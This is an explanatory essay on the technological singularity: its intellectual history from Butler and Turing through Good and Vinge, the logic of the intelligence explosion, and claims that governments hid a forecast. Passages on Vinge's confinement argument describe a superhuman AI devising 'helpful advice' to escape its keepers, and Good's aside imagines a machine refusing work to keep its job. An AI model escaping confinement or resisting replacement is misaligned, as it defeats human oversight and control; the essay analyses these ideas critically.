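# The technological singularity: where the idea came from, what it predicts, and the claim that governments have classified it

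## What is the technological singularity, and what is said to be secret about it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for anyone to foresee what follows. Authors define it differently, but the best-known wording comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Most people who use the term have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, although Vinge also counted computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology as possible routes.

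Some people also believe that a government has already predicted the singularity, often as a takeover by machines, and keeps the prediction secret. The idea appears in published essays, novels and conference papers, some of which give dates for the event. Nobody has produced a document in which a government agency predicts the singularity and classifies the prediction, but the public record can't rule out a document that nobody has found.

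### The terms

The term "singularity" comes from astrophysics, where, as the newsletter Telling the Future explains, it means a theoretical point where gravity grows so strong that the usual equations stop making sense, much as arithmetic does when someone divides by zero. The technological sense refers to a point where forecasting breaks down. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the comparison. He says that a person who falls into a black hole crosses its event horizon, the boundary of no return, while everything still seems the same as before. If he is right, people could pass the singularity without noticing, which may be part of why well-informed people disagree about whether it has begun.

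Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the idea that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The statistician I. J. Good earlier called this an "ultraintelligent machine".

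Good also proposed the mechanism, in 1965, and called it an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine than any human engineer could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

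Compound interest shows on a small scale how a process can speed itself up. A single deposit of $1,000 at 7 per cent a year earns $70 in the first year and about $498 in the thirtieth, because each year's interest joins the sum that earns interest the next year. Good's process would go further, as if the saver spent part of the interest on a cleverer fund manager, who then raised the rate of return as well. Such growth is not guaranteed to continue, because returns can fall and research problems can get harder faster than the researchers get better.

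AI researchers now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The journalist Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, treats it as a threshold that observers can in principle check, since a system either does this or does not. In practice the threshold is less clear. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and added that this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into machine instructions.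 The important questions are therefore how much of the loop runs without people and whether each cycle makes the next one faster.

In the usual account, AGI leads to recursive self-improvement, then an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, and the result is a singularity from the human point of view. A person can accept the early steps and reject the later ones. Shivam notes that writers usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come before the singularity, since reaching human level is different from improving without limit. Vinge would not have called fast technical progress alone a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

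Machine takeover, meaning the loss of human control over the future to AI systems, is another separate claim. An unforeseeable future might be bad for people, and Vinge thought extinction possible. But predicting that nobody can foresee the future is different from predicting that machines will seize control, and evidence for one need not support the other. Believers in a secret government forecast tend to mean both.

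The meaning of the word also depends on who is using it. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same on X. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who brought the word to a general audience, uses it to mean a merging of humans and computers, which he expects around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, objected that none of the executives had defined the term. He then went through the existing definitions: growth beyond human control, a merger of people with machines, the end of our ability to foresee the future, and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He judged that the world had met none of them. Others may dispute his verdict on some of these, but checking each definition in turn is the right procedure,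 and the secrecy claim needs the same treatment.

### Three versions of the secrecy claim

"The government knows about the singularity and is hiding it" can mean at least three things.

- The classified forecast: an agency worked out when the singularity would come, put a date on it, and classified the result. Classified information is information that an authorised official has formally marked as secret because its release would damage national security.
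- The hidden takeover: officials know that machines are going to take control, and they conceal this from the public.
- The secret origin: the idea itself came out of secret government work and reached novelists and futurists only afterwards.

The claim that a forecast was classified is the easiest to test, because it is about a document. Supporting it would require an authentic record, written or adopted by an agency, that states a prediction with a date and shows that an official classified it. Real records of this sort have identifying details. For example, the catalogue entry for *Random Thoughts on Intelligence Information Processing Systems* (1961), a one-page item from the US Central Intelligence Agency's files, gives a document number, an original classification of "C", a date of 15 May 1961 and a release date in 2001. Anyone can use the number to check that the page exists, which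 isn't possible with a screenshot or a second-hand story.

Some items in circulation fail these conditions, including the one on authorship. In 2023 a supposed "CIA document" about how the world will end spread on Instagram. *'CIA Document' Does NOT Explain How The 'World Is Going To End'* (Dapcevich, 2023) traced it to a book by the writer Chan Thomas that had been in public circulation since 1963. The CIA did not write the text but had a 50-page extract in a larger file, and the classification applied to the file.

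To support the claim that governments have classified the singularity, a document has to be about the singularity. *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, an essay Orrin Clotworthy wrote for a CIA journal in 1962 and which was released in full in September 1993, is about using computers to predict elections and the behaviour of foreign leaders, not about machines that outstrip their makers. Clotworthy imagined an electronic "stand-in brain" that would simulate a leader such as Mao Tse-tung and show how he would probably react to events. He thought it would be some time before a machine could learn even to tell the relevant from the irrelevant, though he "wouldn't bet against it" by the year 2000. He also wondered whether American discoveries about mass behaviour could stay secret long enough for the United States to exploit them alone.

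The claim of a hidden takeover is harder to test, because it concerns what officials know as well as what they have written. Confirming it would take internal records, or testimony from named people with access, showing that officials expect a takeover, rather than merely think it possible, and have kept this from the public. Open warnings don't meet that standard and, if anything, count against the claim. The Washington Times (2017) reported that AI "ultimately could destroy humanity" in a story about a government-sponsored study produced for Harvard's Belfer Center. *Singularity Race* (2022), a staff-college thesis by US Army Major Kyle Hopkins, treats artificial superintelligence as a military revolution and is marked "Approved for public release". These publications don't prove that officials hold nothing back, but they do show that the danger itself is not a forbidden subject.

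A CIA article from the early computer age doesn't read like suppressed alarm either. *We Have Been Here Before* (Malphurs, 2026) revisits the article, which Joseph Becker wrote for the agency's journal in 1960 and the agency approved for release in 1995. Becker warned his colleagues against imagining that computers have near-human or superhuman qualities, and told them that the machine "does not 'think'". One article can't settle what a whole government believed, then or since, but this one doesn't support the claim of an early secret forecast.

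Believers in the hidden takeover can also read missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, and then no search can count against the belief. It is therefore fair to ask for positive evidence, which has to be genuine. *NASA mass extinction claims are utter gibberish* (McManagan, 2024) checked an article which claimed that NASA, the US space agency, had long planned for a mass extinction in 2025. The article's source was a real 2001 talk on future warfare by NASA's then chief scientist. But the page with the "depopulation plans" was not among the talk's 113 slides, and its garbled lettering suggested that an AI image generator had made it.

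Showing that the idea had a secret origin would require a classified text that sets it out, predates the public ones, and has a traceable path to Good or Vinge. This version of the secrecy claim seems more plausible at first than the others, because people with government ties do appear early in the idea's history. John von Neumann, whose friend Stanisław Ulam published his remark about an approaching "singularity" in 1958, had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A NASA research centre sponsored the symposium where Vinge presented his 1993 essay, but that did not make the essay secret. The catalogue record for the symposium's proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), lists the distribution limits as "Public", and Vinge's own header allows anyone to copy the whole essay.

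On 16 September 1964, Howard Campaigne told a conference that a machine with no limit on its learning would be "the last invention man will ever have to make". His paper, *Time Is*, is now hosted online by the US Defense Department. Good's famous paper appeared only in 1965, so Campaigne must have met the idea in some earlier form. He credited Good by name, and his pages are marked UNCLASSIFIED at head and foot. On this evidence, Campaigne got the idea from Good and repeated it with no sign that it was secret.

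### Two questions that are easy to mix in

Whether the singularity will happen is a different question from whether anyone has hidden a forecast of it, since an agency could classify a wrong prediction while a correct one sat in a public archive for thirty years. People debate the singularity publicly. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the leading AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" in *Import AI 477*, where he published the lecture he gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. According to The Week, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has dismissed such talk as speculative and "made up". Vinge himself allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all". Showing that any of them is right would not make the secrecy claim more or less likely.

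Governments do keep secrets about AI, and sceptics of the classified forecast can accept that. For example, the CIA held 68 pages of intelligence reports from September 1964 on artificial intelligence research in the Soviet Union. According to The Black Vault's *CIA Scientific Intelligence Reports on Artificial Intelligence Research in the USSR*, the reports were requested in November 2016 under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone ask for federal records, and the agency released them in April 2018, more than fifty years after they were written. They profile a rival's research programme, which is ordinary work for an intelligence service, and the delay in their release is no reason to think the CIA also holds a secret prediction of when the singularity will happen.

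## Who wrote about it before it had a name?

The technological singularity combines two ideas much older than the term: that machines will take over from people, and that progress is speeding up towards some kind of limit. For about a century people mostly wrote about them separately. I. J. Good put them together in the early 1960s, when he argued that intelligent machines would cause the acceleration.

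### Machines as successors

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who later became a novelist. He applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to engines and clocks. Butler traced the development of machines from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time, and noted how slowly animals and plants had developed by comparison. He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped living things. He also suggested that machines could go extinct, as clocks might if watches replaced them entirely.

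Butler then asked what would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that people were giving machines more power every day, along with a capacity to regulate themselves that would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He expected people to become like horses and dogs, and to live fairly comfortably, because the machines would need people to feed, repair and breed them. Machines couldn't yet reproduce unaided, but he pointed out that people already used machinery to make machinery. He thought machine supremacy was only a question of time and called on his readers to destroy every machine at once. If they couldn't, he added, that proved their servitude had already begun.

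It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant this. The letter has a joke about a "fertile union between two steam engines", and in another letter to The Press, in 1865, he treated machines as extensions of the human body instead of a rival species. He later worked the material into a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872). In a 1901 preface, which a newspaper reader cites in Papers Past's *Butler and Mesopotamia*, he traced the first part of the novel to the 1863 article.

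Taken literally, the letter predicts a machine takeover but not a singularity. Butler gave no date and expected the change to come "in the course of ages". He also described life under the machines in some detail, whereas the singularity is supposed to be a point beyond which nobody can predict what life will be like. He considered machines that reproduce, but not machines that improve their own design.

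The British mathematician Alan Turing borrowed Butler's idea of a machine takeover and made it much faster. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this passage as an early argument that machine takeover would rapidly follow machine intelligence. In an extract included in *Irony with a Point*, an article about the talk, Turing reasoned that machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should eventually "expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

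These are reasons to expect machines to keep learning for longer than people can, and to share what they learn, but neither involves a machine designing its successor. Turing's forecast was also conditional. *Irony with a Point* explains that he was discussing whether it would be sensible to build such machines and how people would feel about it, especially intellectuals who feared for their jobs. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as saying that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

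### History that speeds up

Henry Adams, an American historian and great-grandson of President John Adams, was interested in rates of change rather than whether machines could think. In 1904, in what became a chapter of his memoir *The Education of Henry Adams*, he looked at how quickly coal output was doubling. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he generalised from this to a "Law of Acceleration", under which technological change as a whole grows exponentially over the long term. He later extended the law to "Thought", which he believed progressed as regularly as anything in physics. By 1909 he was predicting that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

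The later prediction needs a much stronger assumption than the earlier one. Something that doubles every ten years is about a thousand times larger after a century, but it stays finite however long the doubling continues. A steady doubling in coal output therefore gives no reason to expect infinite output by a definite date. For that to happen, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

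The year 2025 passed without an infinite rate of progress, and no real quantity could have reached one. A trend line that reaches infinity at a given date can show, at most, that the trend must break or the model behind it must fail before then.

The word "singularity" entered this history in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers and died in February 1957. Stanisław Ulam, a fellow mathematician who had known him for 25 years, wrote it for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society (Ulam, 1958, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*). Ulam recalled one of von Neumann's conversations, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Together these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its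 familiar form.

The singularity sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though writers often treat it as a quotation from von Neumann. Ulam put quotation marks around the sentence just before it, in which von Neumann wonders whether humanity might lose interest in science, but not around this one. He wrote only that "one conversation centered on" the subject, without dating the conversation or making clear which of them had come up with the phrase. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, he described his first draft as "written in haste" (Ulam, 1957). The sentence is good evidence that the two men discussed accelerating technology in these terms before 1957, but weaker evidence for von Neumann's exact words.

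The remark also concerns technological change in general. Von Neumann might well have had thinking machines in mind, since he spent part of his last years on a theory of automata that he didn't live to finish, but nothing in Ulam's sentence indicates this. Vinge quoted the remark in 1993 as a forerunner of his own idea, but wrote that von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress", not of the creation of superhuman minds, which was central to Vinge's idea.

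Both men knew "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity. On the next page, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's deep knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, this means extending a function from the region where it is known into regions where it isn't, and a singularity is a point where the extension breaks down. Ulam didn't connect the two remarks, and he may have been using "essential singularity" loosely. But together they come close to what Vinge later meant by a singularity, a point where the known past stops being a guide to the future.

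Von Neumann's reputation is weak evidence for the prediction. Ulam reported that most of his friend's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct". But after the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, and he was wrong. Ulam attributed the mistake to a habit of treating history as more rational than it is.

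### Good's argument

Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His argument is best known from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, but he had been working on it for years by then. His own references go back to a 1951 book review and a 1959 research report for IBM, which Muehlhauser lists as an early description of the intelligence explosion. Good gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft of the paper in April 1963. So Campaigne, who credited Good in 1964, could have got the idea from several places, none of which had to be secret.

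In an earlier version of the idea, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for many times the money they could probably build one with that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it.

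The 1965 paper has no lizard, and the argument takes up only a few lines. Separating its steps makes it easier to see which of them are doubtful:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
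4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step is a definition, so it can't be false, although a machine that fits it may never exist. The second step is hard to deny.

The third step doesn't follow from Good's definition alone. He defined the machine as better than any one person, but large teams design real computers, building on the work of earlier teams. A machine that outperforms every individual engineer might still not outperform the whole industry that built it. This gap may not be very wide, since people could make many copies of the machine and set them to work together.

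### The step that does the work

The argument depends most on its fourth step. If an ultraintelligent machine designs a better one, which designs a better one again, the result is a series of improving machines. But that doesn't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes, and the outcome depends almost entirely on both. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how much the outcome can vary even when every machine designs a better one.

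| Improvement with each new machine | Time to design it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent every time | One year every time | About 117 times as capable as the first machine after 50 years |
| 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on | One year every time | Never more than about 21 per cent better than the first machine |
| 10 per cent every time | One year, then six months, then three months, and so on | Unlimited growth within two years |

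Only the last row is a finite-time singularity, the kind that Adams's straight line to infinity would require. The first row is ordinary exponential growth, which most people living through it would still call an explosion. The second row has no explosion, even though the machines never stop improving. To justify "unquestionably", Good therefore also had to assume that better designers keep finding better designs, and that diminishing gains and harder work don't cancel out the extra intelligence.

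Good offered a little support for the idea of an intelligence explosion. In August 1962 the computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. If so, the human level is not a natural stopping place. But this argument covers only the first step beyond human ability and leaves open what happens at later steps.

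Good had been more cautious in 1962, when he allowed that there might be a "ceiling" to the intelligence of machines, although he thought the odds were against it. He suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons, whether real or artificial, might run into problems of organisation it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. An editor of the book added in brackets at the end of the essay that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Both objections address the right step in the argument, and researchers still disagree about it.

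Good also considered an objection from science fiction, that a machine might refuse to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His reply addresses the machine's motives but leaves open how large the improvements would be.

### The docile machine and the missed date

Good's last step requires the machine to be docile, but he did not argue that it would be. The requirement is strange because people would be relying on the machine itself to tell them how to control it. Without docility, the first ultraintelligent machine might still be the last thing people invent, because they could lose control of it.

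Vinge later complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". This is only partly fair. Good opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he expected the machine to give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he also wrote that the human race might become "redundant". To estimate the machine's value, he started from an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead. But he spent most of the paper on how the brain stores memory and meaning, which he thought people needed to understand better before they could build the machine.

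His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In the 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. One of his supporting estimates was that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors only got there around 2000. His guess about the design has held up better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. Today's leading AI systems do both, whether or not they ever lead to such a machine.

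The missed date shows that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. It doesn't refute his argument for an intelligence explosion, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed. Others kept the idea but predicted a later date. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

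## What did Vernor Vinge predict?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught at San Diego State University, named the singularity and predicted a later date for it than Good had. He came to the idea through a problem with his own science fiction.

### A problem for novelists

Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine Analog printed in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind who, according to Olson in *Singularity*, lives in a secret government laboratory. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a later note, quoted in *Vinge's Law*, Vinge wrote that he had extended technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

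To show how a much cleverer character thinks, a writer would have to be clever enough to work out those thoughts. One way to cheat is to spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, but this only makes the character think faster than the writer, without thinking more deeply.

Most novelists can leave such characters out. Vinge found this hard because he wrote "hard" science fiction, which tries to follow from known science, and he liked stories about interstellar empires. When he projected technology forward honestly, superhuman minds appeared long before the empires did, and everything after that depended on decisions he couldn't imagine. He therefore couldn't write a plausible story set after that date. He argued that the real future can't be predicted past that point either.

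Vinge first used the term in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview with Lightspeed, he explained the idea by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the present, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought the name was the only thing he said on the panel that made a special difference.

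Vinge published the idea in his "First Word" column in the January 1983 issue of Omni, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists as the earliest known use of the term. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He added that science-fiction writers already felt the effect. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, "one needs a nuclear war in between", because only a disaster would hold technology back enough to keep the world understandable.

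His novels got around the problem in other ways. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) use a device that suspends time to reach the far future, where they find an Earth that an evolving humanity has left behind. They miss the singularity, so Vinge never has to show it. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics differ between regions of the galaxy, and superhuman minds can't exist in the region that contains Earth. He called this a "magical assumption".

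The novelist's problem supports the thesis less than it seems to, because a novelist needs a character's particular thoughts and actions, while a forecaster can often manage with much less. *Vinge's Law* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it does, but even a weak player can predict that it will win. The difficulty of imagining superhuman minds is also not evidence that they are coming. The prediction that they will arrive depends on the forecast of technology, and in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, Vinge told Blaschke that his mathematical background did not specially qualify him to reach such conclusions.

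He also softened the claim when people challenged it. In 1995 he told Wired magazine that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, according to a database of predictions at Elon University. Three years later Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. They most often criticised the claim of unknowability. Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that he had no "killer argument" for it. He was ready to defend a weaker version, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also denied that anything would become infinite, so he was not predicting a finite-time singularity.

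### Four routes and a window of dates

The 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opens with a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways of getting there:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
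- Links between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He later added a fifth, "Digital Gaia", in which the small processors built into everyday objects form a network and the physical world seems to wake up.

In a talk, Vinge (2010) called the number of routes to the singularity one of the strongest arguments that it was likely. But having several routes makes it much more likely only if they can fail separately. Vinge himself said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a long stall in hardware would set back all three.

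He also based his dates largely on computer hardware, which had improved for decades along what he called "an amazingly steady curve." The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

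He also reported that experts disagreed widely about how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the brain's computing power. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the time.

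If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap takes about 15 years to close, so computers starting from 1992 would catch up in about 2007. A ten-billionfold gap takes about 50 years, which moves the date to about 2042, well outside the window Vinge predicted. He thought that with the larger gap the singularity might never come, because hardware would stop improving first.

Even with hardware that matched the brain, the software would still have to be written. Vinge expected false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He gave no separate estimate of how long the software would take, a serious gap in a forecast with dates. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised a computing conference, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He recommended preparing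 for several possible futures and presented four, including the singularity. By that standard, the 1993 window is best treated as a rough guess.

### How fast, and how different?

Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tries things out on real bodies. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such trials even faster would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals. As in Good's intelligence explosion, these machines would also create more intelligent ones, even more quickly.

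He later distinguished a "soft takeoff", lasting years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He hoped for a soft takeoff but thought a hard one was plausible, even likely. One of his reasons, in a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* reprints, was how fast malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread. The other was that early humans changed things far faster than other animals could. Neither reason gives much support for a hard takeoff. A worm only copies a finished program, whereas each new machine in a takeoff has to be designed and tested. The rise of humanity also took much longer than 100 hours.

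The 1993 essay also describes two kinds of superhuman mind, one of which, "weak superhumanity", is a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge used it to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that also led to escape.

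"Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better than a human one, not just faster. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, which is only faster, but that the strong kind was a better guide to life after the singularity.

Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. This argument is about incentives and doesn't settle whether safe rules are technically possible.

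### Improving people instead

People usually associate the singularity with AI, but Vinge thought it was very likely much easier to reach by using computers and networks to extend human minds, which he called intelligence amplification. Human minds already work, and he thought building on them ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and making one from nothing.

Vinge suggested allowing teams of humans and computers to enter chess tournaments, and developing network access that didn't tie people to one spot, which phones now provide. He also discussed wiring computers into the brain, and experiments that would connect developing animal embryos to simulated neural structures. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

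This route makes the singularity harder to recognise. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman, people had already crossed the threshold when he wrote. Otherwise, he needed to specify how much help from a computer would be enough, which he didn't do in the essay.

Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was also safer, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it, but he admitted that he couldn't. One of his informal reviewers warned that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also noted that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

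### From extinction to immortality

Vinge called physical extinction "one possibility" and thought it might not be the most frightening. As an analogy, he pointed to the ways people treat animals. Larger minds might keep human-level minds as components, some doing nothing but processing signals. In his best case, humans would become their own successors and live for as long as they could make the universe last. But he thought a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might end up with little in common with the person it had been.

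By 2007, Vinge had become somewhat more hopeful that people would survive. In a talk that year for the Long Now Foundation, he said he wasn't convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity, and that he expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup. The host asked how long the dangerous period would last, when AIs were clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to spare them. "About four hours," Vinge replied. Even if he was right about the backup, that would give AIs a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them in charge.

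### How he thought he might be wrong

From the start, Vinge described what people would see if the singularity were not coming. In his 1993 description, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

By 1998 Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle to the singularity. Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips. Vinge proposed a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount, so a millionfold improvement would bring only twice the gain of a thousandfold one. Exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.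 Vinge said that he wasn't claiming this was true, and that he had no way of measuring "effectiveness".

Vinge suggested a way to tell whether the singularity was coming. If people kept building large systems by conventional software engineering, he would bet against it. If the most powerful systems began to depend on unpredictable methods closer to biology, it was probably on its way. This second sign has largely appeared, because developers now train the leading AI systems as neural networks instead of writing their rules by hand. That supports his prediction, but it shows only that one obstacle was smaller than he feared, not that each system will go on to produce a better one at an increasing rate.

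In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) gave his fullest account of how the singularity might fail to happen. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which huge software projects collapse, so customers stop wanting better hardware that nobody can use. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would allow further progress. By 2040, old nerds in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity. So far this scenario hasn't happened either, as demand for advanced chips has grown.

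He then sketched three long-term futures without a singularity. In "A Return to MADness", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, countries go back to nuclear confrontation and destroy civilisation. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and living standards rise everywhere. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought this much more plausible than the golden age.

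Despite the talk, Vinge still called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". His confidence applied only to futures in which humanity doesn't destroy itself first, and he found it quite plausible that it would.

### What he thought governments could do

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else did it first.

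Vinge's argument that a ban would only let someone else benefit applies to a ban by one country or a few. It doesn't apply to a ban that covered everyone able to do the work and let each country check on the others. Vinge gave reasons why governments would be tempted to cheat, but he didn't show that such an agreement was impossible, and his only example of a ban came from the novel *Dune*.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge treats governments as bystanders who can't stop the singularity, and he never suggests that they know its date and are hiding it. He did assume they might do secret research. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, said that secret military work on intelligence amplification "can't be banned", and recommended much more public research. In his 1998 reply, he imagined two countries racing to build military superintelligence, spying on each other and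 taking greater and greater risks in the final hours. He thought such a race might cause human extinction.

These are hypothetical secret projects, which are different from a secret forecast. Vinge's account would also make it hard for an agency to produce a precise forecast, because he expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

### The thirty years are up

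Vinge presented the essay in March 1993, and in its body he wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created within thirty years. That forecast failed, because by March 2023 nobody had built, or become, anything that surpassed people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", as he later put it. In the abstract, he predicted only that the "technological means" would exist by then. That is hard to test, since the means could exist without anyone having put them to use.

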